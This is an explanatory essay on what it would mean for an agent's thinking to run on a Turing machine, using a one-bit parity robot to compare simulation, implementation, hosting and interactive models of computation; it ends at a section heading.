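# What it means for an agent's thinking to run on a Turing machine, and how that claim would be specified

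## What is a Turing machine, and in what senses could an agent run on one?

A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in 1936 to settle a problem in logic, and it has since become the standard model of what a step-by-step procedure can do. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings, remembers some of what it has sensed, and acts, such as a person or a robot vacuum cleaner. Since the 1960s, many philosophers and cognitive scientists have held that thinking is computation of roughly the kind a Turing machine performs. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, often model their agents as programs from the start. Neither the philosophical view nor the modelling practice establishes what must be true of a physical agent for its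 thinking to count as running on a particular machine.

The phrase "runs on a Turing machine" covers at least four claims, ranging from nearly trivial to very strong. They are easier to tell apart once we know what a Turing machine is.

### The machine and its configurations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines the machine by four items: a finite set Q of control states, a finite set Σ of symbols (the alphabet), a starting state s, and a transition function δ. The tape is an endless row of cells with one symbol in each, and a head stands over one cell at a time. The transition function takes the current control state and the symbol under the head, and returns a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next control state:

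δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

Since Q and Σ are finite, δ fits in a table with one entry for each pair of control state and symbol. Running the machine means applying the table repeatedly.

One small machine in the same entry starts from a tape of 0s and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. It has two control states, writing 0 in one and 1 in the other, and after each write it moves right and switches state. It does this whichever symbol it reads, so its table has four rows, one for each combination of state and symbol. This run uses only two of them, because the head never meets a 1. The other two are still part of the machine's definition, because they specify what it would do on tapes containing 1s. This difference between a machine and a single run of it is central to the dispute over when a physical object implements a machine, that is, when the object's states and changes match the machine's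 in the required way.

A machine's condition at a given moment consists of its control state, the head's position and the whole content of the tape. The table does not show this current condition. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, called the three together the "complete configuration" and the changes from one to the next the machine's "moves". His term for a control state was "m-configuration", which confuses readers of the original. Here, "configuration" on its own always means the complete configuration.

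A Turing machine's table has far fewer entries than the machine has configurations. A machine with 4 control states and 2 symbols has a table of 4 × 2 = 8 entries. If we limit its tape to 20 cells for now, with some rule for the ends, such as that the head stays put, it has 4 × 20 × 2^20 = 83,886,080 configurations, because there are 4 control states, 20 positions for the head and 2^20 ways to fill the tape.

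One could instead number the machine's configurations from 1 to 83,886,080 and list which one follows each. This flat list gives exactly the same sequence of changes, but it has 83,886,080 entries where the table has 8. It also leaves out the regularities that made the short table possible: a step alters at most one cell, the head moves at most one place, and the same eight rules apply wherever the head is. Almost no list of that length comes from an eight-entry table. Each table entry has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible values, so there are 16^8 tables, about 4.3 billion, while the number of lists is 83,886,080 raised to the power 83,886,080. So the fact that a physical system passes through enough different states in some order is no evidence that it has the machine's organisation. Anyone matching a system to the machine has to identify something in it as the control state, something as the head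 and something as the cells.

Philosophers of mind faced the same problem. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that mental states are the control states of a machine with probabilistic transitions. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor replied in 1972 that a person can entertain a potential infinity of thoughts, while the machine has only finitely many control states, too few to give each thought its own state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* suggests that this objection may not be decisive but is strong enough to motivate the search for a better theory. The toy machine has the same shortage, with 4 control states but 83,886,080 total configurations, and letting thoughts correspond to what is on the tape solves it. Fodor's own theory, in which thinking manipulates sentences of an inner language held in memory, takes roughly this approach.

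### Endless tape, and machines that run other machines

No physical agent has an unbounded tape. A Turing machine without one is a finite automaton, which has a fixed, finite set of states and no other memory, and may take inputs and give outputs. Strictly speaking, every computer ever built is a finite automaton, and so is the 20-cell machine. Without input, the 20-cell machine must either halt or return to an earlier configuration within 83,886,080 steps, and after a return it repeats the same loop forever. A machine with an unbounded tape can run forever without repeating a configuration, as the 0101 printer does.

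Turing machines are idealised as having unlimited memory and time so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because either ran out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If a function is proved to be beyond every Turing machine, extra hardware would not help to compute it.

The idealisation is also useful for making claims about agents. Adding one cell to the twenty more than doubles the number of configurations, to 176,160,768, but the table still has eight entries. The table describes how the machine works, regardless of how much tape it has. Someone who says that an agent implements a Turing machine is therefore making a claim about the table, while accepting that the agent's tape is finite. A personal computer has the same limit, since it can mimic any Turing machine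 only until its memory is full.

A single computer can do this because of another of Turing's results from 1936. He designed a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program when that program is on its tape as data. The tape has two regions. One holds the other machine's table of instructions in code, and the other holds a growing record of that machine's successive configurations. The universal machine takes the latest configuration, searches the table for the entry that matches its control state and scanned symbol, marks what the entry prescribes, and copies out the next configuration with the change made. It then repeats the process. Each step of the other machine takes the universal machine many steps to carry out.

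### A robot with one bit of memory

A robot with one light sensor, one wheel and one bit of memory is enough to show where the claims differ. At each tick, the sensor outputs 1 for light and 0 for darkness. Light flips the bit, and darkness leaves it unchanged. The wheel then turns if the new bit is 1 and stays still if it is 0.

| Bit before | Sensor | Bit after | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | still |
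| 0 | 1 | 1 | turns |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | turns |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | still |

If the bit starts at 0 and the sensor reads 1, 0, 1, 1, the bit goes through 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The wheel turns for two ticks, stops for one and turns again. The bit tracks parity, so it is 1 exactly when the number of ticks with light so far is odd.

This parity robot is a finite automaton with two states, two inputs and two outputs. It is easy to turn into a Turing machine on paper. The tape holds the sensor readings, the head starts at the left end, and two control states represent the two values of the bit. At each cell, the machine writes the new bit over the reading, moves right, and enters the control state for the new bit. The transition table has four entries. After four steps, a tape that began as 1011 reads 1101, which is the sequence of outputs to the wheel. The physical robot, however, has no such tape, and where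 it takes its readings depends partly on how its wheel has moved it.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose somebody announces that the parity robot runs on a Turing machine. The announcement could mean any of the following.

- Simulation: some Turing machine, given a coded record of what the agent senses, produces a coded record of what the agent does.
- Implementation: the agent's physical states and changes match those of one particular machine.
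- Hosting: the agent is a program, and a universal machine runs it.
- Whole world: the physical world is a computation, and the agent is a part of it.

Each row of the next table takes one claim as true and gives what follows for the others.

| If this holds | Simulation | Implementation | Hosting | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | no | no | no |
| Implementation | yes, if the match takes in the sensors and motors | – | no | no |
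| Hosting | yes, on the same condition | yes, at a slower pace | – | no |
| Whole world | yes, given a way to pick out the agent | not of any machine in particular | no | – |

The simulation claim is much weaker than it sounds. Any deterministic agent that takes in one bit per tick and lives for 100 ticks can meet 2^101 − 2 different input histories (about 2.5 × 10^30), counting partial ones, and one could in principle list its response to each. A Turing machine with that list built into its table reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly, whatever goes on inside the agent and whatever the laws of physics are. Block's 1981 critique of the Turing test relied on a machine of roughly this sort, which passes the test but, he argued, doesn't come close to thinking. The simulation claim has real content only if the agent's life has no fixed limit, its inputs vary continuously, or the simulating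 machine has to be reasonably small.

It also gives no information about how the agent works internally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that programs model rivers and planetary systems well, but it does not follow that those systems perform computations. The same point applies to the parity robot, which plausibly does compute. One Turing machine keeps a running bit, as the robot does, while another goes back to the start of the tape at every tick and recounts all the 1s. Their outputs agree on every input, but the robot does not implement the recounting machine, because it doesn't store the old readings that a recount would need.

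An implementation claim specifies which Turing machine the agent runs, which makes the claim both useful and hard to establish. It implies the simulation claim as long as the match between agent and machine includes the sensors and motors. If the match covers only an inner part of the agent, such as the part without the wheel, the claim doesn't determine the agent's behaviour.

Hosting is a further claim beyond implementation, and people often assume it without noticing. Critics of the computational theory of mind have objected that the brain is not a programmable general-purpose computer, which assumes that the theory needs it to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following David Chalmers, answers that most Turing machines are not programmable, so a mind could implement one without hosting anything or being hosted. The parity robot is a small example, since its one bit and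 its wiring implement an automaton but it has nowhere to load a program.

The inference does hold in the other direction. If a physical universal machine has the robot's table on its tape, the hardware implements the universal machine and also the robot's automaton, at least if the test for implementation admits a decoding map (the rule that assigns physical states to the machine's states) that reads the robot's bit off the tape. The robot's successive states appear in the region where the universal machine keeps its record, with many of the machine's steps to each tick of the robot's automaton. Running on a host machine does change what the agent is connected to, since a program's "light" may be a number that another program supplies. Whether the agent could discover this is a separate problem.

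Some physicists support the whole-world claim. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin suggested that the universe is a cellular automaton, a lattice of cells that each update by a fixed rule from the states of their neighbours. Others, such as Seth Lloyd, have preferred a quantum computer. If the universe is a cellular automaton, the parity robot is a region of the lattice, and running the whole lattice reproduces whatever the robot does, provided somebody can say which region it is. That is hard, because the cell rule doesn't define a robot, the region's border is unmarked, and the region exchanges influences with its neighbours at every step. So the whole-world claim doesn't determine the robot's own machine, or make the robot a program on a universal machine inside that world. Claims about agents don't imply the whole-world claim either, since a laptop can host the parity robot in a universe with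 continuous quantities and real chance.

### What the Church-Turing thesis supports

The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church arrived at independently, is about what a human clerk can calculate by rote. It therefore doesn't settle whether an agent could run on a Turing machine, though writers often cite it as if it did. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, substantively revised 2023) states the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A method is effective in this technical sense if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil and without any insight.

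Turing argued for it by listing what such a clerk can do. The clerk recognises finitely many kinds of symbol, takes in a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and has finitely many states of mind that bear on the work. A state of mind may be richer than a machine's control state, but what the clerk does while in it still fits in a finite list of rules of the form "on seeing these symbols, do this", and a machine can store all the lists on its tape. The machine can therefore do the clerk's work, but the argument leaves open what happens in the clerk's head. So even for clerks, the case it was designed for, the argument establishes simulation but not implementation. Kurt Gödel objected to the premise of finitely many states, arguing that a mind in use is always developing. If he was right, the argument would fail for simulation too.

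The 1936 thesis therefore supports only the simulation claim, and only for agents whose behaviour comes from an effective method. The parity robot qualifies, since anyone with a pencil could do its job. John Searle drew a bolder conclusion in 1992. He wrote that, given Church's thesis, a digital computer can simulate anything that can be characterised precisely enough as a set of steps, and that it follows trivially that one can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church's and Turing's arguments don't support a thesis about simulating physical systems, and the objection seems right. Searle's conditional may be true, but his conclusion also requires the brain to have such a characterisation, at a level of detail that preserves what matters. A theorem about what human clerks can compute can't establish that claim about brains.

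The claim that a Turing machine could simulate any finite physical agent would follow from a thesis about physics that David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of in 1985. As Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir later worded it, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The thesis is limited to a specified accuracy because classical physics uses continuous quantities, which a machine with discrete symbols cannot match exactly. Nobody knows whether the thesis is true. In 1981, Pour-El and Richards described a wave that obeys the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation and starts from computable conditions but develops in a way that violates the thesis. It is an open question whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. In support of the thesis, Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate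 the behaviour of every discrete, deterministic mechanism, assuming a lower limit on the size of parts and an upper limit on the speed of signals. The known exceptions to his argument are exotic (one exploits the slowing of time by gravity), and none resembles the parity robot.

Randomness raises a different problem. Suppose the robot's bit flipped whenever an atom decayed. If decay is truly random, the infinite sequence of bits would, with probability one, be a sequence that no Turing machine can produce. A machine with a random element could still match the probabilities. That is enough for many simulations, but it is weaker than reproducing the actual run.

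Partly because of cases like this, *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* distinguishes a bold thesis from a modest one and defends the modest one. The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any physical process. The modest thesis is that it can compute any function that a physical system can compute. If the bold thesis is true, the simulation claim holds for every agent. The modest thesis is much better supported, since every computing device built so far conforms to it, but it can be applied to an agent only after someone has shown that the agent computes something, which the thesis does not help to show.

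Neither version establishes implementation or hosting. The bold thesis, if true, applies to a river as much as to a robot, so it cannot be what makes the robot a computer. The whole-world claim looks closer, but the word "simulate" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses: a universal machine simulates another digital machine by computing the same function, while a weather model simulates the weather by producing an approximate description of it. If a Turing machine could simulate every physical process in the first sense, the world would be a digital computing system, but the limited evidence available concerns the second. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses the physical thesis as a bridge between computer science and physics to study the idea that the universe runs on a computer. The thesis is a fair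 premise for that study, but using it this way is not evidence for or against the idea.

All these theses are limited to functions. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, argue that cognitive scientists have read far too much into them. Two systems can compute the same functions and still differ in ways that matter for a mind, such as whether they respond in real time, run several processes at once, or take in new input while they work. Petters and Jung accept that none of this enlarges the set of computable functions, so their argument leaves the simulation claim intact. It weakens the assumption that an agent's organisation must resemble a Turing machine's because its input-output function is computable. They compare the standard machine to the batch computing of the 1950s, which took all its input at the start and returned a printout at the end.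 The comparison is a little unfair to Turing, whose 1936 machines were supposed to print digits forever, and who also mentioned "choice machines" whose next state depends on an outside operator's decision. But his main definition doesn't allow for a reading that arrives partway through the computation, let alone one that depends on what the machine has just done. The parity robot gets a reading of that second kind at every tick.

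## What serves as the tape when an agent senses and acts?

A textbook Turing machine starts with its whole input on the tape and gives its answer when it halts, but the parity robot keeps taking readings and none of its outputs is a final answer. The paper version of the robot avoided this difficulty by assuming that somebody had collected the readings beforehand.

An example shows what the assumption leaves out. The robot is in a corridor of numbered patches with a lamp over each one. The lamps over patches 0 and 2 are on, and the lamp over patch 1 is off. Each time the wheel turns, the robot rolls forward one patch. It starts on patch 0 with its bit at 0, reads 1, flips its bit to 1 and rolls to patch 1. There it reads 0, keeps its bit at 1 and rolls to patch 2. At patch 2 it reads 1, flips its bit back to 0 and stays. On the next tick it is still under the same lamp, so it reads 1 again.

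The readings are 1, 0, 1, 1, just as on the paper tape, but the fourth is 1 only because the robot stood still after the third. If its wheel had jammed, it would have read 1, 1, 1, 1. Nobody can write this tape in advance without knowing what the robot will do. Computer scientists have repaired the model in several ways, which differ in what serves as the tape.

### Two machines that take turns

Researchers in agent foundations have mostly fixed this by giving the environment its own machine. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the agent's machine p and the environment's machine q. p writes its actions on one tape, which q reads, and q writes the agent's perceptions on another, which p reads. Both tapes are one-way, so neither machine can move back along them. Each machine also has a private work tape, on which it can move in both directions.

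Cycle number k runs as follows.

1. p writes an action, y_k.
2. q reads y_k.
3. q writes a percept, x_k, made up of a reward r_k and an observation o_k.
4. p reads x_k, and cycle k + 1 begins.

Before each write, the machine whose turn it is may take as many steps on its work tape as it needs. The work tapes start blank, and the agent acts first, before it has perceived anything.

In the corridor, p is the robot and q is everything else. The reward plays no role here, so let it always be 0. Since q's work tape starts blank, the lamp pattern has to come from q's table; q then uses the tape to track the robot's position. In cycle 1, p's bit is 0, so it writes 0 for "still"; q leaves the robot on patch 0 and writes 1 for "light". In cycle 2, p flips its bit and writes 1; q moves the robot to patch 1 and writes 0. By the fifth action, p has written 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and q has written 1, 0, 1, 1.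 The actions are the successive values of the robot's bit, starting with its initial value.

In symbols, p and q are two functions that feed each other:

y_1 … y_k = p(x_1 … x_{k−1})

x_1 … x_k = q(y_1 … y_k)

The agent's action depends on percepts up to the previous cycle, while the percept depends on the action just taken. p doesn't take the agent's past actions as input, because it can recompute them from past percepts. Any pair of machines that keeps responding produces exactly one endless sequence of actions and percepts, and a single Turing machine with no input could simulate both machines and print that sequence. The pair as a whole is therefore an ordinary Turing machine computation, although p taken alone is open to input.

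The relevant tape for the agent's thinking is p's work tape. The percept tape can't serve as memory because p can't reread it, so a robot that needed to recount its old readings would have to copy each one onto the work tape as it came in. The model also makes the strong assumption that the work tape is private, so nothing q does can erase p's memory or break its head. This assumption is one source of the errors that AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, makes about itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that the environment is one computation that also simulates the agent.

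### The world waits while the agent thinks

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers point out in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* that each of Hutter's two machines, the agent and the environment, is in effect suspended while the other computes. The agent therefore can't know whether its latest percept took a second or a billion years to produce, and the environment has no information about how long the agent took.

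Hutter's arrangement hides differences in speed, as the two programs for the parity robot show. One keeps a running bit, and the other recounts all its readings at every tick. At the hundredth reading, the recounting machine goes back over 100 stored symbols and returns, which takes about 200 steps, while the other machine needs one or two. Under this arrangement, both write the same actions in the same cycles, so no environment can respond to them differently or give the faster one more reward. In a corridor where the lamps change by the clock, at one reading per machine step, about 200 more readings would pass before the recounting machine had dealt with its hundredth.

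Zimmermann and colleagues propose a shared clock instead. They replace both Turing machines with Moore machines, a kind of finite automaton that E. F. Moore introduced in 1956. A Moore machine has a finite set of states S with a starting state, a transition function T that takes the current state and an input symbol to the next state, and an output function G that assigns an output symbol to each state. The parity robot is a Moore machine, with its bit as the state and G(s) = s. The agent and environment step together, and each receives at time i + 1 what the other output at time i. An agent may still think for many cycles, but its last output stays in effect meanwhile, so a car whose controller spends fifty cycles deciding whether to brake doesn't brake during those cycles.

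The shared clock also makes it possible to distinguish an agent that adapts, by finding a better action for the same situation, from one that improves itself, by finding the same action sooner. Under turn-taking, acting sooner has no effect. The agent here is a Moore machine, though, which has no tape. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this partly because the number of states then measures an agent's complexity. The shared clock doesn't seem to require giving up the tape, since two Turing machines could also step together and exchange a symbol at every step.

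The claim that a physical agent implements p specifies the order of events but not their speed, so a robot that takes a year over each action could satisfy it just as a fast one could.

### A work tape that survives from one input to the next

A different repair keeps a single machine and leaves the environment unspecified. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* presents the persistent Turing machine, which performs an endless series of ordinary Turing machine computations. Each computation begins when the machine reads an input from its input tape and ends when it produces an output on its output tape. The machine also has a work tape, and whatever one computation leaves there is still there when the next begins. We can describe such a machine by a function of two arguments:

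f(input, old work tape) = (new work tape, output)

The parity robot needs only one cell of work tape, so a finite automaton could do the same job. If the wheel should instead turn whenever the robot has seen more light than darkness so far, the robot has to keep a tally that can grow without limit, which no fixed number of states can hold. A persistent machine can keep the tally in binary on its work tape, where a million ticks take up about twenty cells.

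Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, calls this a minimal extension of the Turing machine and recommends it for single-user databases and intelligent agents. The hardware is nearly the same as that of Hutter's p, with two tapes for communication and one for memory. But the model has no q, so it does not specify whether the inputs come from a machine, a person or the weather. Goldin characterises these machines' behaviour by their input and output streams. The running-bit robot and the recounting robot are equivalent by that standard, so matching streams again establish only simulation.

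Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann proposed a similar device, the interactive Turing machine. *Reactive Turing Machines* (2011) explains that one version, "with advice", can consult an outside function when it needs to and use the answer in its computation. If no Turing machine can compute that function, the advice lets the device do what no Turing machine can. The same paper is relevant to the conjecture that several persistent machines interacting in parallel can do more than one alone. In the paper's own model, a single machine can faithfully simulate machines that run in parallel, so parallelism adds no ability there.

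### Does interaction compute more than a Turing machine?

Goldin and Wegner, who helped develop these models, make a much stronger claim for them. In *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* (2002), they argue that interactive systems solve problems that Turing machines cannot. Their example is an automatic car that has to drive from work to home. If the car must have all its input before it sets off, it needs a map that includes every pothole and grain of sand, since tiny differences can alter its course. It also needs to know in advance the weather and how every nearby pedestrian and driver will move. They regard it as fatalism to assume that anyone could compute human actions ahead of time, and they conclude that the task has no algorithmic solution, even though a car with a video camera can do it by reacting to the images as they come in.

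Whether this makes interaction more powerful depends on what "compute" covers. Goldin and Wegner take the Church-Turing thesis to be about functions on finite strings, with the input fixed at the start and the output available at the end. They also count getting the car home as a computational problem, and they rank systems by how finely an observer can distinguish their behaviour over a long exchange. In *Are there new models of computation?*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) reply to a paper in which Wegner and Eugene Eberbach made the same claim. They use "compute" in the older sense of carrying out an effective method on some physically possible device. In that sense, a new model is more powerful than a Turing machine only if it can decide some problem that Turing machines provably can't, such as whether an arbitrary program will halt.

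One of Cockshott and Michaelson's two main arguments against the interaction machine is a construction. They start with an ordinary machine that has separate input, output and work tapes, prints a marker at the end of its answer and halts. They then replace every jump to the halting state with a jump back to the starting state. The modified machine reads more input after each answer, with the results of its earlier work still on the work tape. It behaves as a persistent Turing machine, and it is also a standard Turing machine program that never stops.

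In Cockshott and Michaelson's other argument, someone teaches a computer through a teletype (a typewriter connected to the machine) while a punch records every keystroke on paper tape. An identical computer with the same starting program then reads the tape. It goes through the same states and prints the same outputs, so they call the difference between typed input and tape input "essentially trivial".

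The construction shows that a persistent machine's table is a Turing machine's table, so an agent that implements it needs no new kind of mechanism. This is the most important point for implementation. The recording argument proves less. A tape that reads 1011 will take a second parity robot through the same states as the first, but it is the wrong tape for a robot with a jammed wheel, and it exists only because some robot has already made the trip. Goldin and Wegner anticipated this problem when they wrote that the car would usually get the answer wrong if its camera were replaced with a prerecorded video of the road.

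But their own conclusion doesn't follow either. The example compares a car that can see with a car that can't, and the difference between them is the information the camera supplies. At each moment, the seeing car's steering may well be a computable function of the images so far. If so, a Turing machine with those images on its tape would give the same signal. Cockshott and Michaelson concede something close to this with an example of their own, a computer with a start-up chip of 2^19 bits (about half a million) and a blank disk. If the computer takes no input, its disk and output together can never contain more than 2^19 + 1 bits of information, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce them. Once it reads from a keyboard or a network, that limit no longer holds. They accept that the distinction between the two kinds of machine has some practical validity to the extent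 that it amounts to this difference in information.

Goldin and Wegner also argue that an interaction machine has uncountably many possible streams of input and output, too many for even an endless list, whereas a Turing machine's properties are countable. But the parity robot also has uncountably many streams, with only one bit of memory, because every endless sequence of light and dark gives it a different endless sequence of wheel movements. *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (2007) makes a related objection to the idea that Turing machines can't handle endless input, because automata theory already lets finite automata work on infinite words, and Turing machines can do it in the same way.

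The claim has survived the criticism. In a volume for Turing's centenary, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin reported that interaction machines can accept any language, meaning any set of strings, over a given alphabet. There are uncountably many languages but only countably many finite tables, so a finite table alone can't account for this ability.

In *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?*, Abbott thinks computability is the wrong thing to ask about in agents and suggests looking at the results they achieve. He uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program optimised for a single round defects and earns 1 point against a copy of itself. A program optimised for a long series cooperates and earns 3 points a round. Both belong to the same class of programs,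 but the second does better because it can respond to what the other player did. Looking at results seems the most useful way to keep what is right in Goldin and Wegner's position without the claim about Turing machines.

### The environment as the tape

Abbott also divides every computation into a fixed process and a changeable environment, and notes that the dividing line can vary. We can treat a processor as the fixed part and the program in memory as its environment, or treat the program as fixed and its input as the environment. The line can also vary for agents. Hutter and Goldin put the work tape inside the agent, while Andrew Wells puts it outside in his London School of Economics doctoral thesis, *The External Tape Hypothesis*.

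Wells hypothesized that the brain is the control of a Turing machine and the environment is its tape. He was arguing against two schools in cognitive science, neither of which he thought gave the environment its proper role. Symbol-processing theorists held that the brain implements a whole Turing machine, including the tape. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units resembling neurons, held that Turing machines were largely irrelevant to it.

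Wells's hypothesis, which puts the tape in the environment, is closer to Turing's own starting point than the textbook picture is. The human clerk in Turing's 1936 paper has states of mind in the head and symbols on squared paper on the desk. Someone multiplying two twelve-digit numbers by hand keeps only a carried digit and a place in the procedure in mind at any moment, and the rest is on the page. The hypothesis also gives a second answer to Block and Fodor's objection about the shortage of control states. Fodor's own answer was an inner memory, whereas on Wells's view a person with a finite brain can use more paper.

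An obvious problem for the hypothesis is that people also think with their eyes shut. Wells responds to this in his final chapter by adding a self-describing Turing machine as the basis for an account of thinking and of how internal representations develop. A less obvious problem is that a tape cell keeps its symbol until the head changes it, while most of the world can change without the agent acting on it. Rain washes off chalk, and colleagues write on one another's notes. Such an environment resembles Hutter's q more than a tape. Abbott goes further and doubts that any tape or grid could model our surroundings, in which new kinds of things keep coming into existence. The hypothesis looks most plausible for the parts of the world that an agent has more or less to itself, such as a notebook or an abacus.

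### The parity robot with a piece of chalk

The parity robot needs no internal memory between ticks if it can store its bit on the floor, using chalk, an eraser and a second sensor that looks down. A chalk mark stands for 1 and a bare patch for 0. At each tick, the robot reads the lamp above it and the bit below it. If the lamp is on, the new bit is the opposite of the old one, and otherwise it is the same. The robot writes the new bit on the patch where it will stand at the next tick, which is the patch ahead if the wheel is about to turn and the current patch if it isn't.

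| Tick | Patch | Lamp | Mark found | Mark left | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | on | 0 | 1, on patch 1 | turns |
| 2 | 1 | off | 1 | 1, on patch 2 | turns |
| 3 | 2 | on | 1 | 0, on patch 2 | still |
| 4 | 2 | on | 0 | 1, on patch 3 | turns |

The lamps and the wheel go through the same sequence as when the bit was stored inside the robot. The rule table has the same four rows, with "mark found" in place of "bit before" and "mark left" in place of "bit after". But the original robot has two control states and no tape, while the chalk robot has one control state and uses the floor as its tape. It uses this tape poorly because it can't roll backwards and so never rereads its trail. With a wheel that turned both ways, an endless corridor and a few control states, it could have all the memory of a Turing machine.

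The claim that the two robots have the same input-output behaviour assumes a particular boundary between the agent and its environment. If the floor counts as part of the agent, each robot takes in one bit per tick, for the lamp, and puts out one, for the wheel. If the agent stops at the robot's casing, the chalk robot takes in two bits and puts out two, and it is a pure reflex with no memory. In Hutter's arrangement, the second choice moves the mark to q's work tape and makes p a simpler machine. Several researchers have tried to define such boundaries formally, but the record of lamps and wheel movements is the same wherever the boundary goes.

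An experimenter can still tell the robots apart by wiping the floor between ticks 2 and 3. The chalk robot then finds a bare patch under a lit lamp and rolls on to patch 3, while the robot with the bit inside stays where it is.

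## When do physical changes count as the steps of a machine?

The chalk robot and the robot with its bit inside arguably both implement the same two-state automaton. To show that either one does, we have to specify which physical conditions count as 0, which count as 1, and when one must change to the other. On what *Physical Computing* (2022) calls the "simple mapping account", the system's states and transitions must correspond to the machine's. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a version of this idea precise enough to check.

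Their definition starts with two systems. The physical one has a set X of possible states and a rule f that takes its state at one time to its state at a later time. The abstract machine has a set Y of states and a step g. (For a Turing machine, each member of Y is a complete configuration.) An encoding φ then assigns to each abstract state y a set φ(y) of physical states. The sets for different abstract states must not overlap, and for every y

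f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y))

If the system starts in any physical state that stands for y and runs for one step, it must end in a physical state that stands for the state that follows y in the machine. The decoding map reverses φ, taking a physical state to the one abstract state whose set contains it, and is undefined for physical states that belong to no set. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) states the same condition in terms of decoding: letting the physics run and then decoding must give the same result as decoding first and then applying the machine's step.

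φ(y) is a set because many physical states can stand for one abstract state. This is called coarse-graining. In the chalk robot, φ(1) contains every condition in which there is a mark on the patch beneath the robot, whichever patch that is and whatever the rest of the trail looks like. So the place where we look for the bit moves down the corridor with the robot.

The formula requires the match to hold "for every y", including abstract states that the system never enters, so it contains a counterfactual condition. It does not require separate physical parts for the control state, the head and the cells, so the 20-cell machine's 83,886,080 configurations could be that many unrelated regions of X.

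Wolpert and Korbel use a single set of times for the physical system and the machine, so one step of the machine lasts a specified stretch of physical time. The formula has to hold only at those times. If it had to hold at every instant, no electronic bit could flip, because a voltage rising from 0 to 5 volts passes through every value in between. Wolpert and Korbel mention that the physical process could also be allowed to take longer than the machine's own count of steps, though the notation would be heavier. This is necessary for a program that runs on a universal machine.

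The definition is stricter than some uses of the term "Turing complete". Mathematicians have constructed idealised fluid flows in which a path crosses a certain region exactly when a given Turing machine halts. Wolpert and Korbel don't count these flows as implementing the machine, because the construction provides no φ for the machine's intermediate configurations.

### The parity robot in volts

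The formula has no place for inputs, and the parity robot gets one at every tick. The natural extension is to let ψ(x) be the set of sensor signals that stand for input x, and F the physical evolution over one tick under such a signal. If δ(q, x) is the bit that the robot's table gives for bit q and reading x, the condition becomes

F(φ(q), ψ(x)) ⊆ φ(δ(q, x))

for every q and every x.

Suppose the robot stores its bit as a voltage V between 0 and 5 volts. Let φ(0) be the range from 0 to 1 V and φ(1) the range from 4 to 5 V, with the voltages in between belonging to neither. In darkness, the circuit moves V halfway to 0 or 5 V, whichever is nearer. In light, it first replaces V with 5 − V and then does the same.

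| Bit before | Sensor | Voltage before | Voltage after | Range required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 V | 0 to 0.5 V | 0 to 1 V |
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 V | 4.5 to 5 V | 4 to 5 V |
| 1 | 0 | 4 to 5 V | 4.5 to 5 V | 4 to 5 V |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 5 V | 0 to 0.5 V | 0 to 1 V |

All four transitions pass. If the robot starts at 0.8 V and reads 1, 0, 1, 1, the voltage goes to 4.6, 4.8, 0.1 and 4.95 V, which decodes to the same 1, 1, 0, 1 as before. This run never uses the top row of the table, but the claim still depends on that row. For the match to include the wheel, the motor must turn whenever V is between 4 and 5 V at a tick and rest whenever V is between 0 and 1 V.

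Each range in the fourth column is narrower than required, so noise can push the voltage towards the middle by as much as half a volt at each tick without spoiling the match. *Autonomous Physical Computation* makes this kind of margin part of its test for real systems. The test requires that abstract states correspond to regions that can be told apart, and that the physics carry each region to the right successor despite noise.

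*Finite Computational Structures and Implementations* (Egri-Nagy, 2016) also treats inputs this way. It defines each input symbol algebraically, as a transformation of the whole set of states, and an implementation must preserve how these transformations combine. For the robot, light swaps the two states and darkness leaves them unchanged, so two ticks of light must have the same overall effect as one tick of darkness. Starting from 0.8 V, two ticks of light give 0.2 V and one tick of darkness gives 0.4 V, and both voltages decode to 0.

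One reading per tick is still a simple case. Wolpert and Korbel point out that a brain gets new inputs at random times and that its tasks overlap, and they leave computers coupled to an environment for future work. Their own sketch of an agent, which has a memory and an action variable, avoids the difficulty because the agent and its environment evolve independently while the memory changes. They identify the change in the memory during that period as the agent's computation. The parity robot has no such period, since every change of its bit uses a new reading.

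### A fault at 2.5 volts

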